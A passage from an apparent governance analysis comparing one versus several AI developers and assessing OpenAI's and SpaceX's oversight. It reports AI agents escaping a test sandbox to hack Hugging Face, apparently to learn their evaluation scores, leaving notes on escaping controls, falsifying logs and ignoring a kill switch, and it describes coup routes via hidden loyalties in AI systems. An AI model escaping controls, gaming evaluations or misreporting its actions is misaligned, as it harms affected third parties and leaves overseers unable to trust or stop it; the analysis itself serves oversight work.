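If all five developers always made the same judgement, the chance of at least one mistake would be only 10%, the same as for one developer, but all five would make every mistake together. In a less extreme case, a test that all five use might have a 5% chance of being flawed, and the rest of each developer's 10% risk might be independent. The chance of at least one mistake would then be about 27.5%, and the chance of all five making it together would be about 5%, compared with one in 100,000 if their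 risks were fully independent.

Correlation therefore reduces the danger from mistakes that do serious harm even if only one developer makes them, such as publishing the weights of a model that can design weapons. It increases the danger from mistakes that do the most harm when every developer makes them, such as a hidden flaw in every model that hospitals could use. The public would then have no sound alternative, even with five suppliers. An assessor should count independent safety judgements as well as companies, since five developers that all rely on the same outside evaluator may have only one such judgement between them.

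#### When a regulator binds them all

A common rule can restrain the most optimistic developer without merging it with the others. Suppose a regulator must approve every release and independently catches 80% of the mistakes. Each developer's chance of an irreversible mistake falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of at least one among five developers falls from 41% to about 9.6%. That is slightly less than the 10% risk from a single unregulated developer, although a single developer under the same regulator would pose only a 2% risk.

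Voting could reduce the risk further. If a release needed approval from three of the five developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, a bad release would go ahead less than 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues favour majority votes partly because one extreme estimate cannot decide the result. They also ask whether the vote should include people who could never take the action themselves but would live with its consequences. If only the five developers voted, they might all underestimate a harm that falls mainly on other people.

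National rules can also shift the problem from developers to governments. If a release is harmful worldwide and each country makes its own rules, the most permissive government decides for everyone. A regulator that binds all American developers would have no power over a developer in China.

Some critics defend unilateral action. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their advice might have done little good if people had always followed it, because mavericks have been responsible for a lot of progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. This is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers, whom a sole controller would have particular reason to silence. It is less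 convincing for releases that could kill many people, because past successes would not compensate for one catastrophe that nobody could undo.

### How a sole controller could become irremovable

With only one developer, there are no careless rivals to worry about, but whoever controls it may use its advantage to stay in power for good. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and computer hacking.

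#### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need to persuade anybody.

At an AI company, the process could begin with an ordinary business decision to train a system that replaces senior engineers and follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers want the system to have stricter ethical limits, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity. The company's head can then give the system orders that the engineers would have refused or reported.

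A head of state already has formal authority over the armed forces and could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. In one of the paper's scenarios, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A war or other emergency would make this flaw more likely, because the army would rush to deploy the robots.

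#### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. The head of the company that builds the system has the most direct opportunity to arrange this. If AI systems do most of the development work, the head could order them to put a secret loyalty into the next model, which would then put it into its successors. Some of those could eventually design or run military equipment. The army might test the equipment carefully before buying it and still miss the loyalty, because it was introduced several generations earlier.

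A head of state would usually need help from inside a developer. That help is easier to get if the government controls AI development so closely that senior officials effectively run the project. Nationalisation could therefore give a head of state an opportunity that only company executives had before.

#### Exclusive access

The third route requires only that one person have far more capable AI than everybody else. Nobody else has to adopt the AI systems. A company's head could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the newest model because it makes him more productive. A head of state could demand the same on grounds of national security. Employees would find either demand hard to refuse.

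The company's head might use the model to break into military systems, or to build factories and robots that could quickly switch to making weapons. The head of state might use it to monitor opponents, find gaps in the constitution and plan election campaigns until no legislature or court could resist. Either might succeed without defeating the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that about 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, because other forces did not intervene.

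The three routes can reinforce each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, the American government merges all frontier development into one project. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a hidden loyalty into everything the project produces. No outside organisation is capable enough to detect it. When the president later starts escalating a conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

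#### What rivals can prevent

That scenario depends on having only one project. If other developers had similar capabilities, they could examine its models for hidden loyalties, and the army could buy from several suppliers so that no single one could disable or redirect all its equipment. Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk with several developers, since one could pull far ahead or a head of state could pressure them all.

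The paper considers what could happen but does not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power. It describes AI much more advanced than anything available when the paper came out in April 2025. By then, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic, easy to discover and laborious to produce. A comment on the forum post about the paper, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems that few people could supervise. If those systems had aims of their own, they might keep the power for themselves.

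The number of developers may also change without anyone choosing it. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after that point would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. But they acknowledge that older capabilities quickly become cheaper to match, and that more than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, up from four in the two decades before. An assessor should therefore regularly check how long a rival would need to catch up.

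### One Western project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies these concerns to a proposal that Western countries combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of the same researchers, treat "Western" as mostly American and compare one project with several on racing, security and power.

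#### Racing

Competing developers have a reason to spend less time on safety, because a rival may release first. Merging Western companies into a single project would remove that pressure between them, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could reduce the pressure without a merger. Competition sometimes improves safety, since companies have a reason to look for flaws in each other's models, and to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

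The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could widen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a large American project could become bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing might also be hard, even with a comfortable lead, if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

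#### Security

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably better access to government security. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft by China is unclear, but that one project would probably keep dangerous models away from less capable thieves.

One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects also mean more employees who might leak secrets or spy. As with the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of projects, but here the danger is theft rather than bad judgement. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them is 41%, so a single project would be safer unless being a more attractive target raised its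 own risk above that. The case for a single project is weaker if the weakest of the five has no weights near the frontier to steal.

#### Power

A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would probably share its best systems with fewer people, because no competitor would force it to sell them. It would also become more closely tied to the government, because a president's office has limited time and can involve itself much more deeply in one project than in five.

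The founders of a single project could build safeguards into its rules. For example, the project might train and test the basic models but be required to let many companies adapt and sell them. Forethought considers such rules weaker than actual competition because they are a matter of policy and the project would survive if someone dropped them, whereas a company cannot remove its rivals by changing its own policy.

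#### A tentative conclusion and the objections to it

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad overall. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also argue that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

Readers raised several objections:

- *A slower project might be safer.* One reader argued that centralisation would slow development dramatically and that the note had missed this advantage. He cited research on fusion energy, which in his view stalled when funding shifted from many small experiments to a few large ones. Another replied that fusion had needed better materials and electronics, which arrived only later. The American project to build the first atomic bomb was centralised and fast, but it had hardly any earlier Western work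 to slow down.
- *The conclusion depends on how likely humans are to keep control.* Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims at below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher will worry less about which people hold power and more about whether the first project to build very capable AI is careful.
- *The leadership might be poor.* A single project would depend heavily on whoever the government appointed, and a bad choice would leave no other Western project to fall back on.
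- *The project could be global.* This would remove the race between countries in principle. But governments might run secret projects alongside the shared one and use spies to pass on what it learned.

The second objection seems the most important because it changes which harm counts as the worst. Each extra developer adds to the risk if the main danger is a careless developer losing control of its AI, but each capable rival provides some protection if the main danger is a person using obedient AI to escape all control. The objection about speed could support either side, since a project slowed by bureaucracy would not necessarily use the extra time to make its systems safer.

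### Whether developers can slow down alone

In September 2026 the heads of several laboratories publicly discussed the pressure to race. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside each developer, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. A developer can let in evaluators on its own, as Anthropic promised to do, but industry coordination and global cooperation require rivals or governments to join in. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted that Amodei was right.

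The difficulty facing competing developers resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 2. A developer that races while the other waits gets 4, and the one that waits gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the slowdown. A single controller of both companies would choose to slow down, unless it faced the same dilemma with a foreign rival.

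An agreement would also be fragile if every developer had to take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one participant can spoil a joint effort. If five developers decided independently and each was 90% likely to join a pause, the chance that all five would join would be about 59%. A regulator with power over all of them would not need their consent, but it could still fail to persuade other countries.

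Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work. The biologists had far less money at stake than today's AI developers.

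Developers can still pause their own work, as OpenAI did in 2026. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, cited his company's delay of a model for safety and security reasons when he suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. These cases weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But a developer that pauses alone makes only its own models safer, and the rest of the field can continue. Industry leaders' calls for coordination also deserve some scepticism, because an agreement that slowed everyone could protect the companies already in front.

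### Which irreversible harms become likelier

Having several controllers makes harms that any one of them could cause alone more likely, such as publishing dangerous weights, losing them to thieves or releasing a badly tested model to beat a rival. Having a single controller increases the risk of harms that depend on nobody else being able to object or offer an alternative, such as a seizure of political power, a hidden loyalty that no outsider can detect, or a flaw in the only model that hospitals and armies rely on. Loss of control over an AI system could happen under either arrangement, because several developers may cause it by racing each other, and a sole developer may have nobody able to notice its mistakes.

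The choice depends partly on how well regulation works. Suppose that an irreversible mistake and an irremovable controller would be equally harmful, and that only a sole developer could produce the second. On the earlier figures, without a regulator, five developers have a 41% chance of at least one irreversible mistake, compared with 10% for one developer. A sole developer is then safer unless its controller has more than about a 34% chance of becoming irremovable. With the regulator that catches 80% of mistakes, the risk of an irreversible mistake falls to 9.6% for five developers and 2% for one, and the threshold drops to about 8%. Good regulation of several developers therefore makes merging them much harder to justify, provided that none of them, and no single politician, gains control of the regulator.

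## Judging a company governed by a board

OpenAI's directors have the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Since then, two states have supervised OpenAI's restructuring, and in July 2026 the company's agents broke into another firm's computers. An assessor can therefore find evidence for both score sheets in OpenAI's record.

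### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity with a commercial subsidiary, and the charity's board controlled both. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. The six directors were OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They owed loyalty to the charity's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking an investor.

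On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their announcement gave little explanation beyond the charge that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and the board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.

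Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

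The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. He rejoined the board that month.

### Why the board's legal power failed

OpenAI's directors gave way because almost the whole workforce could move to Microsoft, which already supplied the company's computing power and held a licence to its technology. No court or shareholder overruled them. If they had held out, they might have kept a company with hardly any staff while Altman did the same work at Microsoft without a charity overseeing him.

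Suppose directors expect a benefit *B* from taking a chief executive out of charge. There is a probability *m* that he will soon do the same work elsewhere, and the departures that follow his dismissal would cost *C*. Dismissing him is worthwhile only if

(1 − *m*)*B* > *C*.

If *B* is 50 and *C* is 10, the directors should go ahead if *m* is below 0.8. Nadella's offer pushed *m* close to 1, and the staff letter raised *C*. By Monday, even a strong case against Altman might not have justified holding out.

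The directors also weakened their own position by having no permanent successor ready and by not explaining their decision to employees. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In 2024 Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures on several occasions. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had heard Toner's account at the time, though the share sale would still have given them a reason to want Altman back.

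The episode can be seen as accountability working. The four directors would themselves have done badly on Bovens's test, since they answered to nobody in particular and had removed a popular leader without giving proper reasons. Those who would bear the consequences made them think again. But the employees and Microsoft were hardly a neutral forum, since both stood to lose a lot of money and neither represented the public that the charity was meant to serve.

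OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive, so the board did not control the company, whatever the charter provided. Altman came closer to controlling it, as long as the staff and Microsoft supported him.

### What two attorneys general obtained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The parent charity would have kept shares in it but lost control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and so could challenge the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control.

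In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a year and a half of investigation and negotiation and listed concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on keeping the company in California. His intervention is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of an outsider changing a major decision before it took effect. It depended on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so an attorney general would not have the same power over a developer that began as an ordinary company.

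The new structure took effect in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It appoints and removes all the company's directors.

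The two states attached conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, and the attorneys general must receive notice of significant changes in governance. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes California's agreement as binding, which means managers can't remove the committee by rewriting an internal policy.

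None of this made Altman easier to replace. The foundation's directors still depend on staff who could leave. Microsoft could again offer to hire them, as Nadella did in 2023, and under the 2025 terms it keeps its rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Critics want California to re-examine the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The campaign group Economic Security Project asked Bonta to assess whether the foundation's governance guards well enough against conflicts of interest and provides independent oversight of the charity's assets. He is in a stronger position than most regulators because he already has an agreement to enforce, but he may be reluctant to conclude that an arrangement he approved was inadequate.

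### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued in federal court, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He sought $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court could in principle have removed Altman for good, which the old board had failed to do.

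On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict the same day. The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the resulting cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist noted that an antitrust part of the case remained open.

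Time limits like these protect people from having to defend decisions made decades ago, but they also make a change of control harder to undo over time. A private citizen may not understand what a change means until the deadline has passed. Musk told the court that this had happened to him, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been close enough to the company to know.

The case failed, but it made Brockman's work journals public and required executives to answer questions under oath, which few other forums had done. An assessor can count that as evidence of questioning, even though no sanction followed.

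OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. That puts some pressure on a company that needs cash, although the investors may simply have thought the price too high. Brockman sounded more confident in Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, saying the company would list when the time was right.

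If OpenAI went public, it would have to publish a prospectus and regular accounts, and shareholders could sue if these were misleading. Going public would also make its structure harder to change, as at Anthropic, which gives the attorneys general a reason to settle any doubts beforehand.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got out and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the evaluation would score them.

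Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, a point Bonta stressed, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about the attack, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

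The foundation's power to halt a release was of little use here, because the harm came from a test. A committee that meets to approve finished models may never hear about the thousands of experiments that precede them. This seems to be the most serious gap in OpenAI's structure, and better directors would not close it without authority over risky tests and enough information to use that authority.

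Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI at the start of August and told it to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who reported wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The demand for records was sensible but may not have secured a complete account. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents had falsified their own activity logs, and therefore want a separate system to record what an agent does.

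| Forum | What it did in 2026 | Could it compel answers? | Could it stop the tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen states | Wrote to OpenAI in August | Not by letter | Not by letter |
| US senators | Wrote to Altman in September | Not by letter | No |
| Alabama, California and Delaware | Served subpoenas between August and November | Yes | Only through a court |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents in October | Yes | Only through an order or a court |
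| Florida | Asked a court to restrict OpenAI's frontier work | Yes, during the case | If the court agreed |
| California | Sued in November | Yes, during the case | If the court agreed |

Alabama had issued its subpoena by 24 August, six weeks after the attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served one at the end of September. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, and pointed to the stronger safeguards and published findings that followed the attack (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

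Delaware followed in November with a probe of OpenAI, a year after it had approved the company's restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

#### California's case

On 16 November Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, his complaint describes OpenAI's replies as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI could limit what its overseers learned even when they had a legal right to ask. By suing the foundation too, Bonta asked it to answer for the company it controls.

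The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some of them reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. California wants a court to order changes and impose financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI will have a chance to contest these claims. It has called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better and spend more on intervening when agents misbehave.

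Foreign patients are in a weaker position than Californians. Their parliament could invite OpenAI's executives to a hearing but would struggle to force an American company to attend. They might not know that an agent had reached their records until OpenAI or their government told them. A delay between discovery and disclosure therefore leaves them less time to complain or protect themselves.

California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue anyway is some evidence that developers of this size are not too important for a government to challenge, although the suit came four months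 after the attack and a judgment may take years.

#### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the FTC also planned to look at METR. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as on marketing and privacy, and planned to question senior executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety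 failures*.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that when the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The document demands two weeks later advanced the inquiry but settled neither point. The inquiry's independence is also open to question, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force that Engadget considered more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

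### What OpenAI stopped by choice

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

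A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on the 20th and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, an agent involved in a pause had failed to respond to a "kill switch". If so, somebody with the authority to stop the agent tried to do so, but the technical control did not work.

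OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Reversing course was easiest at this point, because no customer yet depended on the model and nobody outside the company had a copy.

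| Decision | Who made it | What an outsider could have required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The August pause in training | OpenAI | A halt if a court had ordered one |
| The September pause in tool use | OpenAI | The same |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A halt by the foundation's committee |

The pause may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI announced it in August, two weeks after fifteen states had demanded that it stop the tests and while it was preparing to sell shares. Managers who expect subpoenas may stop before anyone orders them to. Even so, OpenAI chose how much work to pause and when to resume it. The states had asked for proof of safe testing first, but they could not enforce a request made by letter.

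Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight. An injunction would give an outsider real authority to stop the work. But a judge would first have to weigh evidence that OpenAI largely holds, so a court is better placed to prevent a second incident than a first one.

The federal government had shown with Claude Fable 5 that it could force a released model off the market within hours, but no comparable power halted OpenAI's tests in July, when the company did not yet know what its agents were doing.

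An assessor should also ask who inside OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If the foundation's committee did so against Altman's wishes, that is good evidence that its veto works. If Altman decided alone, the decision shows that he can be cautious, but not what would have happened if he had opposed shelving the model.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

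The reasoning is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma between competing developers. A promise to pause only when ahead is also easier to believe, because the developer gives up less by keeping it.

Critics can reply that the old promise mattered most when competition made it hard to keep. A developer without a clear lead now has permission to continue just when it is most tempted to cut corners, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests the headline was too sweeping, since a company can still pause without a standing promise to do so, although people outside the company can't rely on such a pause until it has happened.

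Anthropic could change the promise because no customer or regulator had a right to enforce it. Its board and trust could have objected, but a commitment that depends on a company's own board lasts only if the directors are willing to defend it. OpenAI's safety committee has firmer support, because two attorneys general made it a condition of the restructuring and could go to court if the company abolished it.

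### The completed sheets

OpenAI scores differently on releases and on internal work, so each needs its own column.

| Question | Releasing a model | Training and testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | 2: Altman or a designated substitute | 1: managers who report to Altman |
| Who must be told? | 1: the foundation's safety committee | 0: no known duty to warn an outside body before each test |
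| Who can question? | 1: the committee and public authorities | 1: public authorities, though California calls the answers thin |
| Who can stop? | 1: the committee | 1: a court, if a state persuades it |
| Who can remove the controller? | 1: directors whom the foundation appoints | 1: the same directors |
| What happened the last time someone tried? | Untested: no veto by the committee is publicly known | 1: states demanded a halt, and OpenAI paused part of its work on its own terms |

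The board's power to remove Altman scores 1, the score for an arrangement that exists on paper, because the one attempt to use it failed. For the decision to dismiss a chief executive, the answer to the last question would score 0, because three of the four directors who tried it lost their seats.

The reversibility sheet covers the tests that led to the July attack, the dismissal and the restructuring.

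| Question | July 2026 tests | 2023 dismissal | 2025 restructuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo it? | The tests can stop, but the intrusion has happened | Yes | Possibly, with more difficulty after a listing |
| Who can order it? | OpenAI or a court | The board | A court, or the parties by agreement |
| How fast? | OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify its role | Five days | Probably years |
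| At what cost to the controller? | Delayed models and lawsuits | Three directors' seats | Possibly the listing |
| Has anyone done it? | Yes, OpenAI paused some of the work | Yes, under pressure from staff and Microsoft | Musk tried and sued too late |

A board gives an AI developer a second group of people with a legal right to examine a release and refuse it. It also gives public authorities a body they can support or take to court. Because the foundation and its safety committee existed, the attorneys general could preserve the foundation's appointment rights and give the committee legal backing, and Bonta could later name the foundation as a defendant.

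A board loses its power over the chief executive when its threat of dismissal is no longer believable. Whether the threat is believable depends less on the charter than on whether the company has a successor the staff would follow, and whether a large partner would immediately hire the dismissed executive. Directors should settle both matters while they are still on good terms with the chief executive. They also need to hear about dangerous tests before the tests begin, because in July 2026 the harm was complete a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

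## Judging a company controlled by one person

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive and used it, although the dismissal did not last. At SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, chief executives Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each hold most of the votes. Musk controls xAI, now called SpaceXAI, through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, which publishes much less about how it is run.

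### What a sole controller can do

A sole controller can turn down investors' conditions without fearing for his job. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, a group of investment officials wrote to object to the terms they expected. Fortune (2026) found that the registration statement SpaceX issued on 20 May contained every provision they had criticised. Investors still bought the shares, although only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds most of those votes.

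The person in control can also stop a product within a day, because nobody else has to agree. Outsiders also know whom to ask about a decision. Zuckerberg, for example, has signed public letters explaining why Meta publishes the weights of some models.

The same freedom lets a controller make large promises on impulse. The National reported that Musk pledged one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in a post on X, his social network. Giving a share to each of about 73 million children would cost about $10.7 billion. He gave no details, including whether the shares would come from him or from the company. A board would normally settle that before anyone announced such a gift.

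### What is missing

Nobody can dismiss Musk from SpaceX without his consent. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal clause "not common", since boards usually keep at least the formal power to replace a chief executive. CII (2026), an American association of large investors, complained to SpaceX that Musk's extra votes have no time limit. It wants such votes to lapse within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholder agrees to keep them.

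Neither SpaceX nor Meta has a rule that would pass control to someone others have judged fit for it. According to Particle News, only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive SpaceX's ten-vote shares, so his heirs might inherit control of a frontier AI developer. Meta warns in its annual reports that Zuckerberg's shares would pass on his death to people or entities he has designated. Meta's directors could appoint a new chief executive, but whoever inherited the shares could replace the directors if the shares kept their extra votes.

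Musk's businesses also overlap. In 2024, leaked Nvidia emails showed that he had diverted 12,000 advanced chips from Tesla, his car company, to X. He replied that Tesla had nowhere to use them. In January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it would invest $2 billion in xAI, and SpaceX bought xAI a few days later. Musk ran the companies on both sides of each deal, so shareholders needed someone independent to check whether the price was fair.

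Musk's political ties make it harder to trust the bodies that might judge him. He spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, worked in his administration until May 2025 and quarrelled with him in public a week later. An American regulator might go easy on Musk while he and Trump are on good terms and pursue him when they are not, so an assessor could learn little about his conduct from either response.

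### Four failures at Grok

Grok answers questions on X, where millions of people can see a mistake at once. It failed badly at least four times between May 2025 and January 2026.

| Failure | What had changed in the system | What xAI or X undid, and when | Where the pressure came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025: claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers | Somebody had altered Grok's standing instructions | Removed the change within about a day | Users and journalists |
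| July 2025: antisemitic posts | An update had brought back old instructions | Deleted posts and stopped text replies after about 16 hours | Users, campaigners and foreign governments |
| November 2025: Holocaust denial in French | Unclear | Deleted the post within days | Campaigners, French ministers and prosecutors |
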